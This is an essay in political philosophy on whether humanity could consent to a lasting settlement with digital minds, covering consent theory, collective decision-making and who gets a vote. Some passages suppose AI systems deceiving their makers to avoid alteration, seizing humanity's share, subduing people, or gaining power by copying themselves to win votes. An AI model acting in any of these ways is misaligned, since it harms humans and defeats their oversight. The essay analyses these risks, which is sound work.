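# Can humanity consent to a lasting settlement with digital minds?

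## What would humanity be asked to agree to?

A digital mind is an AI or an emulated brain (software that reproduces the workings of a biological brain) that may have experiences or interests that matter for its own sake. A settlement between humans and digital minds would be a lasting arrangement over resources, territory, rights or government. Philosophers and AI researchers have begun to sketch such arrangements, mostly by asking which terms would leave both sides well off. A separate question is whether anyone could accept those terms for humanity. Billions of people would have no part in drafting the settlement, many would object to it, and if it lasted long enough, most of the people living under it would be born after its signing.

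Philosophers still disagree about whether a computer can have experiences. Functionalists hold that a state counts as a thought or a pain because of the role it plays in the system that has it, so a system made of silicon could have thoughts and pains just as one made of neurons can. Others think experience depends on biology, or that no account of how a system works could settle whether it feels anything.

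For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in February and March 2025. The median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, 20% that one will exist by 2030 and 65% that one will exist by 2100. The survey used a narrower definition than the one above, counting only systems capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample, drawn partly from digital-minds research groups and AI safety organisations, probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important.

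The same respondents expected fast growth. Assuming the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040, their median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) examine how such growth would affect a universal basic income. Software can be copied quickly, and a digital mind might live well on much less than a human needs. If every mind received the same stipend, the payment would fall towards what a digital mind needs to survive. Giving money to whoever would benefit most would also disadvantage humans, since the money that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year. An ordinary rule of equal treatment could therefore leave humans without enough to live on, even if no one wished them ill, which gives humans a reason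 to want terms in place beforehand.

### Four kinds of settlement

The plainest kind divides resources: so much energy, matter or money for humans, so much for digital minds.

Another option is to divide territory. Caviola has suggested, as a speculative idea, that humans keep exclusive political authority over Earth while digital minds govern the rest of the reachable universe. Digital minds could visit, work and trade on Earth but could not vote there. The arrangement resembles a strong state beside a weak one, and it likewise depends on the stronger party continuing to respect the border. Digital minds might come to see the human territory as wasteful, much as people today would see a tiny nation that spent trillions of dollars per inhabitant.

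Humans and digital minds might instead live in one society, with digital minds as legal persons who can own property, make contracts and sue. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) separates instrumental grounds for legal personality (companies have it because it is useful) from inherent grounds, which rest on what the entity is. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues for a "Synthetic Social Contract" on partly strategic grounds. An AI system that complies only to avoid being altered or deleted has a reason to deceive its makers, so humans would do better to offer terms that a rational agent would choose to keep. Digital minds could be legal persons without having the right to vote, but that right would be harder to refuse them once they had legal personhood.

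The most far-reaching kind of settlement hands over powers of government. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) considers a limited version, in which a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human at nearly every task) holds binding authority over a restricted domain. Rost checks this arrangement against six requirements, including accountability and the power to correct or shut down the authority, and finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might repair two of them. Rost thinks political theory has no answer yet to the other two problems, which are how an authority can justify itself to people who cannot follow its reasoning and how people can contest the decisions of something that outperforms them at everything.

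A real settlement could mix all of these, and it would need an enforcer. Perhaps this would be one of the "treaty bots" that Bostrom and Shulman imagine, which are AIs built to interpret and enforce an agreement. The kinds of settlement differ a good deal in what humans could later take back. A government can revisit a division of property if it keeps its powers, but it may be unable to revisit anything once it has given them away.

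### The 99.99% bargain

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might qualify by living cheaply, by thinking thousands of times faster than a brain and so fitting more life into a year, or by enjoying pleasures longer and more intense than human ones. They compare three policies:

- A: humans get all resources.
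- B: super-beneficiaries get all resources.
- C: super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, C is about 99.99% as good as B, because it diverts only one ten-thousandth of resources from the minds that make best use of them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that for an ordinary human, C may be more than 90% as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be a fortune. If a coin toss would otherwise decide between A and B, each side could expect roughly half the value of its best outcome. On these estimates, C would give each side at least nine-tenths of that value for certain.

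The human half of this depends on how rich the world becomes. A 0.01% share equals humanity's present wealth only once the total has grown ten-thousandfold. If the total grows a millionfold, humans end up a hundred times richer than now, but even that falls short of 90%. If every tenfold rise in wealth mattered equally to people, a millionfold increase would give humans six such steps under A and two under C, which is a third of the gain. C always gives humans four fewer steps than A, so it would reach 90% only if the total grew tenfold forty times over. The 90% figure makes more sense if human wants level off, so that past some point of health, security and comfort, further resources add little. This is plausible for most people's private lives, but less plausible for someone who hopes that humans will one day fill the galaxy.

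Shulman and Bostrom regard the split as a sensible compromise between moral outlooks and a hedge against being wrong about ethics. They think the harder task is maintaining it. Once digital minds outnumber and outpace humans, something has to stop them from taking humanity's 0.01%. One option is to design them to favour the arrangement, which raises the question of whether an agreement counts when one party built the other to agree. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman doubt that informed consent reliably protects even an AI as capable as a human adult, particularly when someone has engineered the consent.

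### Good terms and valid consent

Consent is an act by which someone gives permission or takes on an obligation, and it is valid only if the person is competent, informed and free. A patient's signature gives a surgeon no permission if the patient was heavily sedated, or if the surgeon got it by hiding a serious risk or threatening the patient's family. The act must also be identifiable, such as a signature, a vote or a spoken yes. Being pleased with an outcome is not such an act, and neither is the fact that one would have agreed if asked. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a formal study of group decisions, starts from the observation that people have traditionally understood consent as something an individual gives. Humanity's consent would have to be collective, meaning agreement attributed to the group as a whole, and it is not obvious that the same conditions apply.

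How strict these conditions are depends on what a person is agreeing to. They are least strict when someone accepts a benefit. If digital minds offered humans a new medicine, for example, people could take it and stop if they were dissatisfied. The conditions are stricter when someone waives a right, because that person must hold the right, have some idea of its worth, and give up only their own share. Policy C looks like a benefit to someone who compares it with life today, but like an enormous waiver to someone who thinks of the cosmos as humanity's inheritance.

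Authorising a ruler requires the most from the person consenting, because it covers commands that nobody has issued yet, including ones that person will hate. Nobody can be fully informed about those commands when they agree.

None of this depends on whether the terms are good. A neighbour might sell a house while its owner is abroad, get twice the market price and pass on every penny. The owner may be delighted, but the owner did not sell the house, and the neighbour had no authority to. Political philosophers similarly distinguish a government's legitimacy, meaning its right to rule, from its power to rule and the quality of its results. Rost cites David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring that someone who knows better is therefore entitled to give orders. Rost also uses Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which holds that even a perfectly kind ruler dominates people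 who have no effective control over that ruler.

Some philosophers think authority can be legitimate without consent. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. Evan Fox-Decent grounds the state's authority in its duties as a kind of trustee, which the governed need not have chosen. A generous settlement might meet either standard without a vote. But Rost points out that Raz's test depends on people being able to judge the authority's record, and that a trusteeship has to remain revocable. Both conditions are in doubt when an authority is vastly more capable than its subjects, so a settlement would still be hard to defend even if it did not need consent.

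There may also never be an act of agreement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes "accumulated delegation", in which people and institutions hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems seem more capable or reliable. Each transfer may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which humans challenge decisions or change course. This dependence would amount to permanent disempowerment only if humans had no realistic way back. In that case, they would be living under something very like a settlement, even though there was no particular moment when anyone accepted it.

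### Who says humanity must be asked

Rost reports that prominent researchers regard building superintelligence without explicit humanity-wide consent as an impermissible imposition, and cites two works in support. One is a paper by Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI. Rost's reference list gives the paper's subtitle as "ASI without humanity's consent is theft" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), but the actual subtitle is about closing the gates to such systems and does not mention consent or theft.

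In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) allows that people may eventually choose to build more sovereign systems, or even to let machines run the world, but wants any such choice "made deliberately by humanity as a whole" after "meaningful global inclusive discussion". This demand for a collective decision comes close to a demand for consent, but a discussion can include everyone and still end without anyone agreeing to anything.

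The other work Rost cites is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose main argument is about extinction. Someone who accepts that argument has reason to deny that any company may impose the risk on everyone else, but how everyone else could validly accept the risk is a separate question.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers, more than 133,000 by Rost's count in April 2026, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that development can go ahead safely and under control. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that in a poll the institute ran alongside the statement, 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence before scientists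 agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present state of unregulated development. Aguirre commented that the developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable and that the institute had, though the institute had polled Americans. A poll can measure buy-in only as an attitude, because respondents don't give permission or take on an obligation by answering.

The heads of AI companies joined this argument in November 2026. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei had said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in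 a 2024 essay had imagined AI systems distributing resources among humans as one possible future economy. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected any "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI defended human agency; both run competitors of Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

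Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post, quoted in Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. In a fuller Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), he distinguishes AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that carries out a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that the post did not address the earlier remarks. The distinction is real, since a passenger in a driverless car has not agreed to be ruled by it. It is harder to apply to the economy in the 2024 essay, because deciding who gets what is a large part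 of what governments do.

Some critics say consent should have been sought earlier. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres complained that AI companies were acting without the people's consent. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that a legitimate process would begin with whether to build such systems at all, and that Amodei has made that choice for everyone else. Lovely is sure that no public would vote to build them. This is a prediction, but the American poll gives it some support. Amodei told CBS in September that, after years of work, a combination of democratically elected governments might exercise "some kind of joint governance" over the technology. Lovely asks whether any country's public would say yes in a referendum or a citizens' assembly. A referendum in one country would exclude most of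 the world, and even joint governance by democracies would exclude everyone who lives elsewhere.

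## Can billions of people consent as one?

Even if every adult on Earth could vote on a settlement, some would vote no, and it is unclear how everyone else's consent could count as theirs. Political philosophers met the same problem when they tried to explain how a state gets authority over all its citizens. Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. On his account, everyone founding a state first agrees to form a single community. The majority then decides for all of them, because each member accepted majority rule by joining.

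Locke thought a community could hardly work any other way. Illness and business keep people away from assemblies, and those who attend disagree, so a community that needed everyone's agreement for each decision would not last beyond its first day. A member who had to obey only the decisions he liked would have taken on no obligation. Locke also argued that a body must move one way, the way the greater force carries it. This is less convincing, because a body can also stay where it is, as a club does when a motion fails to get the two-thirds its rules require. Locke himself let communities set a higher threshold by express agreement.

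The first step requires unanimous agreement only among those who join. Locke says their pact does no injury to anyone else, since people who stay out keep the freedom they had before. Under a settlement on behalf of humanity, nobody could keep that freedom by staying out. If digital minds received the whole universe beyond Earth, a person who refused to sign would lose any claim to it, just like those who signed. Locke's argument could support a settlement among volunteers who gave up only their own shares.

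### Tacit consent and the sleeping passenger

Few people have ever sworn to join the state they live in, so Locke relied on tacit consent. He argued that people agree to obey a country's laws by owning land there, lodging there for a week or merely traveling on its roads. The obligation ends when they leave. A foreigner who lives quietly under a government for a lifetime owes it obedience but doesn't become a member, because Locke thought membership requires an express promise.

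Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but argued that it hardly ever exists because almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. Even in the English revolution of 1688, which Locke's admirers held up as a model, a majority of seven hundred people changed the succession for nearly ten million. Hume did not doubt that most of the ten million were content with the change, but they had no say in it.

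Hume also denied that staying in a country amounts to consent. He argued that people can consent by staying only if they believe they have a choice, and that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left it. The man does not accept the captain's rule by remaining on board. Hume thought the best case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws. Under a settlement that covered the whole planet, nobody would be in that foreigner's position, however rich or mobile they were.

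Simmons updates the argument in *Political Obligation and Authority*. People seldom take oaths of allegiance except under threat of coercion. Voting is not consent to the state either, because everyone understands that citizens must obey the law whether they vote or not. Residence is an especially weak candidate for consent, because anyone who leaves must move to another state that makes similar demands. Simmons leans towards the view that few citizens, if any, have a general obligation to obey. He concludes that they should judge case by case, not that they should bring their states down. A useful, decent institution may deserve support even if nobody promised it.

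Silence can still be consent under some conditions. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of a paper from 1976, gives his example of a chairman who announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the board has agreed. For this to work, people must know that their consent is in question, have a reasonable time to object, and know when that time ends. Objecting must also be fairly easy and must not seriously harm the objector. The sponsors of a settlement could meet some of these conditions by announcing a deadline to the whole world. They would fail the condition about harm if objectors ended up shut out of an economy that digital minds ran.

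Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, recounts Hanna Pitkin's objection that Locke's state governs people who never agreed exactly as it governs those who did, which makes consent irrelevant. Pitkin thought legitimacy must depend on how good the government is. Simmons replied with an analogy to promising. A promise to help a friend commit murder does not bind, but an ordinary promise to meet someone tomorrow binds because it was made, not because the meeting is valuable. Decent terms could likewise be necessary for valid consent to a settlement without being a substitute for it.

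Even if people would have agreed to a generous settlement had anyone asked them, that doesn't mean they consented to it. In Simmons's example, I might gladly have bought your land last year had I known it was for sale, but I don't owe you the price today. Other philosophers, notably John Rawls, ask what idealised and fully rational people would accept. Simmons thinks these arguments are really about the quality of institutions, because if ideal people would accept an arrangement for its justice, that justice is what gives everyone else a reason to support it. That may be a good reason, but it would apply equally to any other just arrangement, so it cannot explain why people owe obedience to this one in particular.

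### The outvoted and the holdout

People who vote against a settlement have not consented to it, even if the majority votes yes. Locke can treat the result as their own act only because of an earlier agreement to follow the majority, and the world's eight billion people have never made one. Taking part in the vote isn't such an agreement, since someone may vote no just to limit the damage, expecting the winners to impose the result anyway. A higher threshold would reduce the number of objectors, but if all eight billion people voted and 90% said yes, 800 million would still have refused.

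Requiring unanimity would respect every refusal, but it would let one person block everyone else. It would also almost certainly fail. Even if each of eight billion people independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the expected number of refusals would be eight, and the chance of none would be about one in 3,000. A single holdout could also demand a fortune to sign.

Giving everyone a veto over acting also favours waiting, which can carry risks of its own. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* gives the example of someone who lives in an upstairs flat. Driving slightly raises the risk of death for pedestrians, and staying at home slightly raises the chance that the floor collapses on the neighbour below. The pedestrians and the neighbour cannot both have a veto, because the person has to do one or the other. Turning down a settlement could also be dangerous if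 humans then had to compete with digital minds without agreed terms, so people who wanted the protection of a settlement could demand a veto over the refusal.

### Three voters and two conditions

Companies and courts avoid the problem of outvoted members by acting as single bodies. When a board approves a contract, the contract binds the whole company, including any department that opposed it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have worked out what a group needs in order to act as a single agent. It must form judgments about the world, have aims, and act on both. It also needs procedures that keep its judgments consistent, because a group that judged a contract both safe and unsafe could not act sensibly on either.

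Majority voting does not guarantee this consistency. Suppose three people are deciding whether to accept a settlement, and all agree that they should accept it only if it is both safe and fair.

| | Is it safe? | Is it fair? | Accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cem | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority judges the settlement safe, a majority judges it fair, and a majority rejects it, even though each voter is consistent. This is called the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts and called it the doctrinal paradox.

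In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the difficulty is general. They considered methods of combining judgments that allow voters every consistent set of views, give all voters equal weight and treat every proposition in the same way. When the propositions are connected as they are here, every such method produces inconsistent or incomplete group judgments for some pattern of votes. The result resembles Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences.

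A group therefore has to relax one of these requirements. In the case of Ana, Ben and Cem, whoever chooses which one also decides the outcome. If the three vote only on the conditions and let the decision follow, they accept the settlement. If they vote only on the settlement, they reject it and have no collective view of why.

Voting on each condition separately can even approve a settlement that every voter rejects. If there were a third condition and each of the three voters rejected a different one, every condition would still pass by two to one. With ten voters and ten conditions, the same thing could happen with 90% support for each condition. Voters also have a reason to misreport their views. Ben, who thinks the settlement is safe but unfair, could defeat it by voting that it is also unsafe.

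Members of an organised group can accept such results if they agreed to the rule beforehand. But if one worldwide majority judged the settlement safe and another judged it fair, that would not show that most people accept it, let alone that humanity does.

### Can humanity make a decision?

Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, argues that humanity cannot make decisions. She adopts Carol Rovane's account, on which a group becomes an agent once there is a group-level commitment to rational unity, meaning to arriving at one consistent set of beliefs and preferences. Humanity has no such commitment. Collins distinguishes making decisions from having abilities, which she accepts humanity does have. For example, people together can make the planet uninhabitable, although no one could do so alone.

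If every human being decided to halt climate change, Collins would count billions of decisions, each under the control of the person who made it. A large majority's decision would not be humanity's either, because a majority can decide for a group only if the group has a rule that lets it. Discussion doesn't change this. People on an internet forum may talk one another into the same view, but each still makes up their own mind.

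Conditional promises, such as "I'll go for a walk if you will", seem closer to a group decision because together they settle what both people do. But Collins describes two drivers who each resolve to turn left if the other does. Their resolutions may jointly cause both turns, but it would be strange to say that a group had decided to turn left.

If she is right, a unanimous worldwide yes would be eight billion separate consents. That would probably be good enough, since nobody would be left to object. But if some people refused, there would be no larger agent whose consent could cover them.

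Schwenkenbecher argues in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* that people can act jointly, and hold duties jointly, without forming a group agent. Strangers on a beach might share a duty to form a chain and pull out a swimmer whom none of them could reach alone. The idea helps less with consent, because joint consent again requires unanimity. The co-owners of a house, for example, can sell it jointly only if each of them signs.

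Humanity could acquire the organisation it lacks. Collins allows that new commitments create new group agents, and states already negotiate treaties and run permanent international bodies. But someone would need the authority to found such an organisation for everyone, which political theorists call constituent power. People who had never joined could also object to the organisation, just as they could to the settlement.

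### Permission from groups in genetics and geoengineering

Genetic researchers already ask whole groups for permission. A person's genome carries information about their relatives and community, so a volunteer's consent does not cover everyone the research may affect. *Cultural, ethical, legal, and social considerations in genomics research with Indigenous Peoples*, a review of the literature, recommends that researchers get collective consent from a community's own governing organisations before approaching individuals or national ethics committees. Taiwan requires group consent by law for research on its Indigenous peoples, who are about 2% of the population. According to *Social and Communicative Functions of Informed Consent Forms in East Asia*, researchers there need the group's consent again before they publish, because the results could stigmatise the whole group.

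Communities differ over who can speak for them. In North West Cameroon, most participants in *Perceptions of consent, permission structures and approaches to the community* said that permission should come first from the *fon*, a traditional ruler, and a researcher there reported that people tend to agree once their leaders do. In *A qualitative study using traditional community assemblies to investigate community perspectives*, people in western Kenya described choosing representatives and then calling a public assembly to discuss the research. By contrast, in *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model*, an elder in a Yoruba community in Nigeria said that the ruler "does not give consent for the people". Three of the four elders, 80% of the researchers and 60% of the focus-group participants thought individuals could decide for themselves whatever the ruler approved.

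Group permission for research usually supplements individual consent. A community can keep researchers out, but its approval does not oblige any member to give blood. A settlement with digital minds would need a stronger kind of collective permission, one that also binds people who refused. The closest parallel is publication, since members who took no part in a study cannot opt out of what its results imply about the group. A community that approves publication does decide for its dissenters, but it has a council, ruler or assembly that its members already recognise.

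No one could opt out of solar geoengineering. One version would put sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Critics often say that nobody should do this without the world's consent, but *Consenting to Geoengineering* points out that very few researchers have examined what such consent would be. The paper distinguishes explicit, implied and hypothetical consent, and finds that most of the discussion accepts only explicit consent. It traces this preference to a particular political ideal, and warns against insisting on explicit consent while that ideal is open to debate. The warning is reasonable, but Hume's and Simmons's objections to implied and hypothetical consent still apply.

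Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that the consent of states and citizens to solar geoengineering is not absolute and can be overridden. That may be right in an emergency. A firefighter may break down a locked door, for example, but the owner still hasn't agreed to it. People who imposed a settlement to avert a catastrophe might also act rightly, but they could not later hold everyone else to it as if those people had agreed.

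Some geoengineering is going ahead without any worldwide decision. The Planetary Security Initiative (2025) reported in October that private start-ups were selling credits for balloons that carry sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere, and that funding for sunlight reflection was growing. The world has no body that could consent to or refuse these projects on everyone's behalf.

### Fair procedures instead of consent

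Many political theorists think that when people need a common decision but disagree about it, a fair procedure obliges the losers to accept the result, whether or not they consented. Thomas Christiano grounds democratic authority in public equality, which requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. On his account, someone who defies a fair democratic decision gives their own judgment more weight than their fellow citizens'.

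Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that majority voting gives each person's view the most weight it can have while giving everyone else's the same weight, and that it doesn't require anyone to pretend to agree. People who are outvoted have not consented to the result, but they were still treated as equals.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that refusing consent has no effect when refusing would be wrong. He calls this normative consent. In his example, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells an able passenger to help the injured. The passenger cannot escape the attendant's authority just by declining to accept it.

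One reply is that the duty to help injured people explains the case by itself. This reply is close to Simmons's objection to hypothetical consent. Estlund's idea supports a settlement only if refusing the settlement would also be wrong. That is plausible if refusal would start a war, but much less so if someone rejects the 99.99% bargain because they think humanity should keep more than a ten-thousandth of the cosmos.

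Fair-procedure theories suit billions of people better than consent theories do, because they can justify binding a minority that did not agree. They fit ordinary politics best, where the losers can campaign to reverse a decision. A permanent settlement would take that chance away, so the people who were outvoted would have to accept much more.

Rost raises a different difficulty, which is that theories of legitimate government assume rulers and ruled have minds of roughly comparable ability. This assumption did not need stating because it had always been true. Christiano's public equality depends on people being able to recognise equal treatment, but they might be unable to tell whether a vastly more capable authority was treating them equally. Rawls wanted political power to rest on reasons that all citizens could assess, and they might be unable to assess such an authority's reasons.

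Rost distinguishes reasoning that nobody can follow from reasoning that someone keeps secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court let judges consult a risk-scoring program whose workings its maker kept as a trade secret. People could have understood the program if the maker had disclosed how it worked. They might be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning even if it disclosed everything.

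If a central bank explains itself poorly, legislators and their economists can still question its governors, check inflation against the target and replace the people in charge. These safeguards can make up for one another's weaknesses. But they all depend on someone being able to judge how well the authority is doing, so under a far more capable authority they would tend to fail together.

Rost considers the objection that a test built from democratic theory was bound to fail such an authority, and replies that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for instance, largely meet its standard for accountability, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails its standard for legitimacy. This shows that the test can tell institutions apart, but a theory that judged authorities by outcomes alone might be more favourable. Rost thinks such a theory would still need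 an independent way to assess those outcomes. If better tools let people understand a superintelligence's reasoning, the problem of justification would become a technical one.

The argument is mainly about living under a digital mind's authority. In a vote on whether to accept that authority, the voters would still be one another's equals, so a fair vote might carry some weight. But they would need to understand the terms, which would be difficult if a superintelligence had drafted them. Hume relied on a similar equality in his account of the earliest governments. He thought they must have begun in consent because people are so nearly equal in strength and understanding that nobody could have subdued a multitude alone. A digital mind might be able to, and would then have less need for people's consent.

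## Who counts as humanity, and do digital minds have a vote?

Before anyone can hold a vote on a settlement, someone has to decide who may take part. A vote cannot make that decision, because it would need its own list of voters, and so would a vote on that list. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely neglected it. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democratic theory cannot solve it, because democracy is a way for a group to make decisions and the group has to exist first.

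*The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (Arrhenius 2018) gives the example of Northern Ireland. Voters there and in the Republic of Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement in referendums, while the British government acted for the people of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist might have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, which an Irish nationalist would have regarded as gerrymandering, though both could have been committed democrats.

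A vote of all humanity seems to avoid disputes over borders, since it excludes no one for living on the wrong side of one. It still leaves open whether children can vote, what to do about people nobody can ask, and whether digital minds can vote.

Arrhenius thinks Whelan was too pessimistic. If democracy is an ideal of sharing power fairly, and voting is just one way of approaching it, the ideal can help identify who should take part. Theorists have mostly relied on two principles to decide this.

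### Everyone affected or everyone subjected

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects. The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone subject to the decision, meaning everyone under rules that someone else issued to guide their conduct and that are generally followed and enforced. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini calls these two the front-runners, ahead of a third principle that gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties.

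The Barsebäck nuclear plant illustrates the case for the all-affected principle. Sweden built it just across the water from Copenhagen, so Danes would have borne much of the harm from a serious accident, but they had almost no say in where the plant went.

It is hard to work out who a decision affects. Suppose a council can build a road through either of two villages. If only the people whose lives the decision changes may vote, nobody knows who they are until the council has chosen. Robert Goodin therefore argued for including everyone whom any of the options could affect. But the council could also spend the money on something else entirely, so Goodin concluded that, ideally, almost everyone alive would have a say in almost every decision, wherever it was made. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, objects that theorists adopted the principle to draw boundaries,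 which it fails to do on this reading.

This objection matters less for a settlement that covers the planet, because "everyone" is roughly the right answer on the human side. The principle is harder to apply to digital minds, since the terms would influence which of them ever exist. A settlement that gave them 99.99% of all resources would probably lead to far more of them than one that gave them 1%. The settlement could affect all these possible minds, as well as people not yet born, and none of them can vote.

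Whelan and Dahl also worried that the principle seems to require a different electorate for every decision, an objection Arrhenius (2004) discusses in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. Arrhenius replies that an ideal can guide institutions even if nobody could follow it exactly. He also thinks people should have more influence when they have more at stake. That could work against humans, because super-beneficiaries get more well-being out of the same resources. A human who might lose everything could have less influence than a digital mind that might lose a much richer life.

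The all-subjected principle is based instead on coercion. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that coercion always puts one person under another's will, so a state must justify its coercion to the people it coerces, through institutions in which they can take part as free equals. Good laws are not enough, because an enlightened autocrat could issue them too. Since a closed border coerces the foreigners it keeps out, Abizadeh concludes that citizens have no right to control it alone.

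Arrhenius replies that this principle may also include everyone. Swedish law requires him to wear a seat belt even if he never gets into a car, because he would be liable if he rode without wearing one. By the same reasoning, South African law binds the whole world, since anyone could go there and break it. Ludvig Beckman has proposed a narrower version, in which people are subjected only if they have duties under the law and are subject to the institutions that enforce it.

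A founding vote raises a further difficulty because the rules don't exist yet. The voters would have to be those the settlement would bind if it passed, and who they are depends on its terms.

### Applying the principles

Children qualify under both principles, and they would live under a settlement longer than the adults who voted on it. About three in ten humans are under eighteen. Lagerspetz limits the all-affected principle to competent adults, and states do something similar when they set a voting age. Parents can consent to medical treatment for a child, but it is hard to see what would entitle them to give up the child's share of the cosmos.

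People living under dictatorships count too. Abizadeh's standard requires that they take part freely, so neither their ruler's signature nor a referendum supervised by the ruler's police would meet it. Going ahead without these people would give them no more say than they have now, but waiting for them to be free would let any dictator delay the settlement.

Some peoples avoid all contact with outsiders. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, have repeatedly driven visitors away, and Indian law forbids anyone to approach. A settlement that changed the climate or who controls the Earth would affect them, though on Beckman's version they would not be subjected to it as long as its enforcers left them alone. Asking for their consent could expose them to fatal diseases, so it is not feasible to get informed consent from every human being, even if nobody refuses.

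Digital minds would qualify under both principles if a settlement allotted them resources and bound them by its rules. In *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?*, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2022) argue that, to be included, an entity must also have political standing in its own right and be capable of political judgment or action. An emulated mouse might meet only the first of these further conditions, and a program that could debate policy but had no interests of its own might meet only the second.

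A digital mind that had learned from centuries of human writing might have more in common culturally with a voter in Lagos or Lima than the people of North Sentinel do. Culture may therefore be a poor reason to leave digital minds out, though it is the most obvious one.

### Treaty partners or fellow members

A digital mind could have a strong claim to a say in the settlement without having a claim to vote alongside humans. A house sale requires both buyer and seller to agree, but the buyer has no vote on whether the seller accepts. Similarly, if humans and digital minds are the two parties to a treaty, each side decides for itself, and digital minds have no vote on the human decision, however much it affects them.

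If digital minds and humans are instead members of one founding people, they vote together, and humanity does not give separate consent. A country can adopt a constitution by referendum even if most voters in a particular town oppose it. Likewise, a joint vote could approve a settlement that most humans voted against.

The type of settlement does not decide whether humans and digital minds approve it separately, as parties to a treaty, or together, as joint founders. A division of territory looks like a treaty, but two peoples can also make a treaty to form a common state. A country that joins the European Union approves its accession separately from the existing members, and its citizens help elect the common parliament only after it joins. Humans and digital minds could likewise separately ratify a settlement that made them fellow citizens.

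Separate ratification makes most sense if the two populations start out apart. Digital minds that had worked in human companies and obeyed human laws for twenty years would be more like long-term residents than a foreign country, and reclassifying them as foreigners just before the vote would be an easy way to silence them. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) leaves open whether humans and artificial persons would share a constitution or deal with each other as separate peoples. Abizadeh's argument counts against letting either side impose a border that coerces both, but separate ratification might satisfy him, since he does not require any particular form of participation.

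A treaty also needs a second party that can make decisions. Collins denied that humanity can, but digital minds might find it easier. Bostrom and Shulman note that if an AI's goals don't refer to the AI itself, copying it produces a population with identical goals. Such a population could plausibly agree unanimously, while eight billion humans almost certainly could not.

### Ten billion copies

The same ease of copying would cause trouble in a joint vote. Suppose 8 billion humans and 10 billion copies of a single digital mind each cast one vote. The copies would have about 56% of the votes and could pass a settlement that every human opposed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

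Raising the voting threshold only raises the number of copies needed. With 8 billion humans and 10 billion copies voting, the copies would need 2 billion human votes to reach a two-thirds threshold, but with another 6 billion copies they would need none. Reaching a 90% threshold without human votes would take 72 billion copies in total.

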